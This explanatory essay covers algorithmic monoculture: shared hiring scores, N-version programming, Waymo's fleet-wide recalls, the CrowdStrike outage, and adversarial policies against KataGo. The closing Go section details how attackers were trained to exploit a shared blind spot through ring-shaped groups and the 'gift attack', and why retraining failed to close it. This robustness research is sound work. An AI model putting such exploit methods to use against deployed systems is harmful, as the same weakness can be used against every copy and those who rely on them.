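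It also depends on opportunities being limited. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as an exception, because nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. The difference can be much larger for approvals that have no quota. Suppose five banks each refuse to open an account for 2% of applicants because their software flags a risk of fraud. If the banks share the software, 20,000 in every million applicants cannot open an account at any of them. If the banks' judgements are independent, the expected number is 0.003. The banks have no fixed number of accounts to give out, so refusing one person doesn't help another.

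Creel's argument is about software that screens CVs, which is closer to the bank example than to the model with three candidates, because any number of employers can decide that a person is worth considering, just as any number of pymetrics models could recommend the same applicant. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing this stage is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, though they grant that it may give applicants confidence and practice at interviews. But if a shared screen passes the same few hundred people to every employer, the interviewers never see anyone else and cannot correct its mistakes.

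### One target or many

A shared score also gives everyone who wants to game it a single target. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to one employer's score, while real study adds 3 points to every score. If ten employers share one score, the trick adds 10 points at all of them. If they use ten different scores, the trick adds an average of only 1 point per employer, so studying helps an applicant more.

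But an applicant needs only one job. Hedden and Raghavan note that the applicant may still do better by gaming one employer's score, because 10 extra points at one employer can be worth more than 3 at all ten. They suggest that employers share the average of the ten scores instead. Gaming one score then adds 1 point at every employer, while studying adds 3. This works only if the ten scores respond to different tricks. If all ten reward the same keywords in a CV, averaging them doesn't reduce the benefit of adding those keywords.

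People also gain more from gaming a shared target, as Medicare Advantage insurers found with diagnosis codes. But a single fix can then make a trick useless everywhere.

### Options that nobody tries again

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it leads to too little learning. Suppose people choose between two suppliers by looking at which has the better record so far. If the better supplier has bad luck early on, everyone who sees the record avoids it, so it gets no chance to recover. When everybody consults the same record, they may all avoid the better supplier permanently. If five groups keep separate records and each has an independent 20% chance of giving up on the better supplier, all five do so only 0.03% of the time.

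Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this result. Over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely than people in separate groups to end up wrong about which option is better. The theorem assumes that everyone takes the option that looks best at the moment. But large platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn show some less certain options to learn about them, and even a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough information.

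In hiring, firms cannot all hire the same person, so they also have to try some less obvious candidates. To see whether that solves the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. The firms started with a few observations of each candidate and learned from everyone's results after each round. Firms that started with separate observations still hired better people than firms that all started with the same ones. Firms did best when they pooled every observation at the start and shared one estimate. This suggests that the ordinary shared system did worse mainly because it began with less information.

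### When individual errors add up

The hiring models measure harm by adding up the quality of each hire. Sometimes, though, the total harm is larger than the sum of the individual errors, and then errors in the same direction do extra harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models such a case. When 10,000 farms independently misjudge how much fertiliser to apply, the excesses and shortfalls largely cancel out across the region, but they don't if all the farms use one model that recommends too much.

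For models of equal accuracy, the total loss is

L = (r/2) × [1 + λ(ρH + (1 − ρ)/n)]

Here r is the average squared error of a recommendation, n is the number of farms, and λ is the weight given to the collective harm. The quantity ρ is now the share of the squared error that is common to all users of a model. H is the sum of the models' squared market shares, which is 1 if every farm uses the same model and 1/3 if three models have equal shares. With Belgaid's main settings of λ = 20, ρ = 0.25 and n = 10,000, the part in square brackets is 6.0 for a single model and 2.7 for three.

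Real models differ in accuracy, so moving farms away from the most accurate one increases the average error. Belgaid took published accuracy figures for nine types of model on five Moroccan cereal crops and kept the best three for each crop. Dividing the farms equally among the three raised the average squared error by between 23% and 99%. Belgaid therefore looked for the best division that raised this error by no more than 10%. That division reduced the modelled total loss by 10.89% to 41.53%, depending on the crop, with an average of 19.41%.

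These percentages depend on values that Belgaid chose for illustration, including how much the collective harm matters. If it doesn't matter, diversity only reduces accuracy. The accuracy figures also measure how well each model reproduces an existing recommendation service, so they don't show the effect on harvests or pollution. The study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any benefit. In the study, the benefit also shrinks quickly when different models make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the reduction falls to between 1.19% and 15.94%, and at 0.95 it almost disappears.

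### Ensembles and lotteries

An ensemble is meant to keep the information in many separate judgements while giving everyone the same answer. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 1,000 simulated candidates. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' scores led to the best hires in every case. Separate scores were almost as good, and an ordinary shared score did worse. Separate scores use the information less efficiently because each hiring decision draws on only one firm's opinion, while the ensemble draws on all of them.

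The size of the gain again depends on how independent the errors are. In the simulation, each firm's error had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.16, but if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.37. Averaging also cannot correct a mistake that all the algorithms share, such as using medical spending to measure need.

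Ensembles can also be expensive. One employer may give a personality test while another looks at social media, and a central score that combined the two methods would need both kinds of data for every applicant. Including the opinions of human recruiters would require every recruiter to assess every applicant, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates who receive a low shared score. That incentive is weaker in a public service, where no rival office can gain from correcting the mistake.

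Creel prefers that individual firms add some randomness to their decisions. Suppose several employers share a score and reject everyone below 60. If each instead held its own lottery for people scoring between 55 and 65, with a 50% chance of passing, someone in that range who applied to four employers would have a 6% chance of being rejected by all four. Employers lose little if the score barely distinguishes these people, but they lose more as the lottery extends to people whom the score distinguishes reliably.

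Lotteries do not create jobs, so the case for them rests partly on fairness. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with unequal claims to something should get unequal chances of it, instead of the strongest claimant always winning. Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded, and add that a lottery can be less fair even on Broome's view. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job outright to the stronger candidate is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin. Apart from fairness, a lottery would give employers the random check on the score that Sarah Bana recommends.

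### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long tried to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the system uses the output that most of them produce. A fault in one version then does no harm as long as the others don't fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers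 ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

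Every common fault the researchers found in their early analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes while leaving the common ones. They did not blame the specification for the shared faults.

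Knight and Leveson stressed that this result doesn't make separate versions useless. By their published counts, an average program failed about 702 times in a million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two failed together about 37 times, compared with about once if failures had been independent. A majority vote would therefore have failed roughly one-nineteenth as often as an average single program, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

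The programs were short and all written for the same task, mostly by people with little professional experience, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need.

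Separate versions can be useful even without a vote. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs gave different results. That protects passengers from any fault that affects only one program, as long as stopping the trains is safe.

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing everything several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But versions written by one language model may all reflect the same misunderstandings, as the students' versions did.

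### Several models from one set of data

Lenders that train machine learning models on the same records may all wrongly reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that whether they can avoid this depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values, so retraining with new random choices can help, even on the same data. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods whose prediction about a person rarely changes when they are given a different sample of the same kind of data. Suppose such a method is wrong about a particular person 5% of the time, and its prediction differs between two such samples at most 1% of the time. For at least 90% of possible datasets, three models trained on the same data will all be wrong about that person at most 0.8% of the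 time.

Methods this stable need a lot of data. When only a few models are needed, Cohen and colleagues find it more efficient to train each on its own sample. If one model has a 10% chance of being wrong about someone, three models trained on separate samples of the same size are all wrong about that person only 0.1% of the time. Splitting a fixed amount of data between two models can also help. Each model is less accurate, but in some settings the guaranteed upper limit on how often both fail is lower than for one model trained on all the data and used twice.

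Other errors occur because the data lack information, and retraining on the same data cannot fix them. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of good borrowers with an unusual employment history. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject the whole group. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

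## Driverless cars that share one software driver

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses the same driving software in all its cars. If the traffic lights failed in a city with 1,000 human taxi drivers, some would stop and wait, some would edge forward and a few would do something foolish. A thousand Waymo cars would all follow the same rules, so if those rules handle a situation badly, every car that meets it is likely to do the same.

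Waymo installs new software gradually, so cars can run slightly different versions for a few weeks. It also has two generations of the software in service. Even so, it reports in its recall filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In a recall over a badly made part, that share is often much lower. A software recall is mainly a legal notice, and no car has to go back to a workshop. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* points out that Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to worry about owners who skip an update.

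### Gates and school buses

One early fault involved chains and gates across the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 16 collisions with these barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was hurt in the collisions, which Waymo attributed to the way its software detected or responded to the barriers. Waymo reduced this design weakness through a series of updates.

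American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had not caused the problem before. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off.

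The underlying mistake was that the software could prioritise keeping out of a bus's way over waiting for the children getting off it. The mistake had stayed hidden until engineers changed a different part of the software.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. But Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In one case a student was still in the road. The district wrote in a letter quoted by GovTech that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

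At least one later passing had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers make this mistake too, but correcting one driver does not correct the others.

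### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

The software's rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

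In a hypothetical fleet, remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait half an hour. A team with ample capacity for scattered requests can therefore be overwhelmed when one event affects many cars at once.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but they became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Waymo paused its service in the area, told cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

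That repair makes the cars less dependent on people, which removes some protection if the software misjudges a junction. But a remote assistant can also be wrong, as in the Austin case.

Two other weaknesses are harder to fix with a new rule. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned of hundreds of stalled robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

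### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles of both software generations, all restricted after this one event. The restriction was temporary, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

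Freeway roadworks proved harder. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

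The second cause resembles the school bus fault. Avoiding a hazard is usually right, but not if it means driving into a lane where people are working. The updated software gave construction zones a higher priority, recognised them better and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and gradually brought back passenger trips on freeways from late July.

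### The freeway ban

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

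On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and called them an imminent hazard to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department believed the hazard remained despite Waymo's earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To lift the ban, it must show that its driverless cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

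The department has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause made sense because the cars in those cities had the same software driver. A shared design gives a regulator unusual influence outside its jurisdiction, since evidence from one road near Burlingame was enough for Waymo to stop freeway rides in Florida.

Potter reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". When three cars with the same software enter the same closure, they have probably repeated one mistake, so "isolated" describes them less well than it would three human drivers, who would each have made their own.

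On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When it filed, Waymo was still developing the closed-lane remedy but had reportedly already deployed the hand-signal update (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

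The June recall applied only to the fifth generation of the software, but the closed-lane incidents reported in November involved both the fifth and sixth (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). So having two generations gave little protection, perhaps because the same company designed both.

### How safe the cars are on average

The case for a shared driver is that it crashes much less than people do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

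The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

Waymo said its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have been in about 1,026 such crashes, and Waymo's cars were in about 185. The rates are roughly 3.8 per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo.

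The human rate is an estimate, because nobody knows how people would have driven the same trips. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, many of them Waymo employees, took police crash records for the places where Waymo operates, matched them by type of road and vehicle, and adjusted for unreported crashes. These adjustments are debatable, but even if the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be 73%.

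An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026)).

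Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make the record hard to interpret. Waymo's cars drove many of the 270 million miles with software that is no longer in use. Passenger trips on freeways began only in November 2025, so the average probably reflects mostly driving on city streets.

The average has a further limit. If a type of accident has never happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

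1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For an accident that affects one car at a time, each mile is roughly a separate trial. With no such accident in 270 million miles, the rate is probably below one per 90 million miles. But a blackout tests every car in the city at once, so it counts as only one trial, however many miles the cars drive during it. If a fleet had come through three blackouts without trouble, its chance of failing in the next could still be as high as 63%. A new software release also counts as one trial, because it tests a single design. After 50 releases without a fleet-wide fault, the chance of one in the next release could still be almost 6%.

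Injury crashes are also a proxy for safety. Waymo reported no injuries from the gate collisions, the school bus passings or the November roadworks incidents, so none of them affects the 82% figure. A stalled car that delays an ambulance wouldn't affect it either.

Avoiding 841 injury crashes is a large benefit, and a fleet-wide failure would have to be both severe and fairly likely to outweigh it. The mileage record is not enough to determine how likely such a failure is.

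### The CrowdStrike update

The largest recent example of one fault affecting many machines involved security software, not driving or a badly chosen priority. The software, Falcon, is made by the American company CrowdStrike, and large organisations install it on their computers. It works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike regularly sent its security software, Falcon, small files describing new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines had failed. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

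CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this kind of file listed 21, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never looked it up. One of the July files required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. It read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

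This was purely a glitch. The mismatch had been harmless for months until a new file exposed it. Waymo's rule about obstructing buses had similarly been harmless until the August release.

The company's analysis found several missed chances to catch it:

- Its tests had always allowed any value for the 21st input.
- The program that checked new files assumed that Falcon would supply all 21.
- Falcon did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list.
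- CrowdStrike did not try the new file on a few computers before sending it to the rest.

CrowdStrike already let customers stay one or two releases behind on Falcon itself, but that protection did not cover the small files, which went to everyone. After the failure, the company promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived.

The repair took much longer than the damage. Many machines crashed each time they restarted, so they couldn't download a correction. Staff often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. A remote update can repair a machine only if the machine still works well enough to receive it. The loss of mobile networks in San Francisco suggests a similar risk for cars.

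### Releasing software in stages

In a *staged release*, a company sends an update to a small share of its machines, watches for problems and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that failed and stopped when it noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed.

Waiting also has a cost, because the other 99% go without the update. Suppose each update has a chance p of a fault that the first stage would reveal, a broken machine costs D, and each hour of delay costs c per machine. Waiting w hours before sending the update to the remaining machines is worthwhile if

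p × D > (1 − p) × w × c

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and each broken machine costs $500, waiting an hour is worthwhile unless the missing protection is worth more than about 50 cents per machine, as it might be during a fast-moving cyberattack.

The formula assumes that the first stage reveals the fault. That is reasonable for a fault that crashes a computer within minutes, but the school bus fault showed itself much less often. Its 12 known citations came over about 50 days, or roughly one every four days across the fleet. A trial on 5% of the cars would have led to about one citation every 80 days, so a two-week trial would have had only a 16% chance of producing any. Citations undercount the incidents, so the real chance of detecting the fault was somewhat better. Still, the first event that Waymo linked to the fault came on 22 September, after the company had widely deployed the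 software mid-month.

Staging can also slow a repair. Waymo took 12 days to install the school bus correction on every car, and the last known citation came on 14 November, while it was still doing so. Its filings show how much the speed of repair varies:

| Fault | Earliest event in the filing | Change reached every affected car | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 |
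| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Roadworks | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 0 |

Most of that time went on finding the cause, writing new software and testing it. The flood response was so quick because Waymo only had to restrict where its cars drove.

New behaviour can do harm that nobody predicted, so a company should usually release it in stages. A restriction on where or when the cars drive is easier to check and can go to every car at once. But a restriction that makes cars stop where they are can block streets, as happened in San Francisco, so the cars also need somewhere safe to go.

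## Go programs beaten by a strategy that works on every copy

Traffic exposed Waymo's faults by chance. An attacker can instead search for a situation that a program handles badly and then create it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

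The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it plays better than any human.

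KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its objective was to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly, so the proxy and the true objective are the same.

### How the researchers trained the attacker

The attacker was a second, smaller neural network that could only make legal moves. Its training differed from KataGo's in four ways:

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself.
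- It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, and then to more search, as its results improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule created a new weakness, because in some standoffs the right move is to pass.

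The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and this one exploited a weakness that was much harder to fix. The table shows this attacker's results against the ordinary KataGo, without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

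The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, KataGo lost most of those games even with 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as had gone into KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it is a poor Go player. The researchers let the public play it on an online server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it as both black and white.

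### Rings of stones

The attacker begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. For much of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring. The loss is so large that it effectively decides the game.

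Wu suspects that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again. If a ring has three liberties and the count goes round three times, the ring appears to have nine and looks safe. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero, suggests that the network overcounts eyes in the same way. That would explain its confidence, since groups with two or more eyes almost always survive.

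Wang and colleagues found some support for the idea that the ring shape itself causes the mistake. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but barely affected the score or the best next moves. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, though this doesn't prove that double counting causes the mistake.

### Why a correct objective was not enough

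A network learns mainly from the situations it meets in training, and rings are rare in normal play. If rings decide a share f of games and the program misjudges a share e of them, the weakness costs it

share of games lost = f × e

Suppose rings decide one game in 100,000 and the program misjudges every one. It loses only one extra game in 100,000, so correcting the mistake would barely improve its training results, and tests against ordinary opponents will probably miss it. But if an attacker can produce a decisive ring in almost every game, the same mistake will make the program lose almost every game.

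In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even though one could call beating yourself only a proxy for beating everyone. KataGo fell short of this because its practice games covered too few of the positions that an opponent could create, and a better definition of winning would not have helped.

### One weakness in many programs

Every copy of a KataGo version contains the same network, so an attacker can develop a winning strategy on a private copy and then use it against any other. Without further training, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness extended beyond KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also handicapped because it still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network.

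People transferred the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Pelrine as an expert-level amateur. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the KGS server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

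Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tencent does not publish FineArt's code, so keeping a program private gives little protection if a similar one is public. Separate teams built these programs, but the programs share a weakness, as did those written by the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Using different versions of the program helped a little against the automated attacker. After the attacker trained further against a newer KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%. An organisation that used several versions could therefore weaken an attack specialised for one of them. It would be less protected against a person who understood the general idea and could adapt it.

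Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for about three years, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 400 games against the retrained program using search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the program at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

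Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. One was Wu's extra training, which had continued. For another, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo.

The last defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it played at roughly the level of top human players.

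| Defence | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on rings, up to December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| Extra training on rings, up to May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 467% |

The attackers did better when the defenders searched less. At 4,096 visits, they won 65%, 75% and 59% of games against the first three defences. The 467% figure for attacking the transformer is high because it includes the training of the original attacker, which the researchers then adapted. The adaptation took about 410 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

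Extra training mostly taught the programs to handle the rings they had already seen. After nine rounds of training, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in most games. But a new attacker that had not taken part in those rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, using only 5% of the defender's computing. With more search, at 4,096 visits, that attacker won only 4% of games. The new rings differed from the old ones mainly in size, position and the stones inside them, differences that matter little to a human defender. The training also made the defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games with equal search.

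The transformer's results suggest that convolutional networks are not the main cause. Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation, since a program that only plays itself may never face a strategy it wouldn't use.

The researchers also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, calls it the "gift attack". KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search.

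More search alone is not a practical way to fix KataGo's weakness against rings. Wang and colleagues found that 500,000 visits were enough for KataGo to find a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made a losing one. But the fully trained attacker had learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games this attacker had won against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion.

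### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct later test in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in final form in 2025. Their network alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. The improvement is large, but those games came from an old attacker, and earlier defences had also worked well until researchers trained new attackers. The network also learned from human games, so the result doesn't show how the design would perform after training by self-play.

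In summer 2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a game analysis service that adopted them, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is good evidence that the networks are stronger, but the earlier transformer also played well and still lost to circular groups. Testing whether the new networks are more robust would require training a new attacker against them. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

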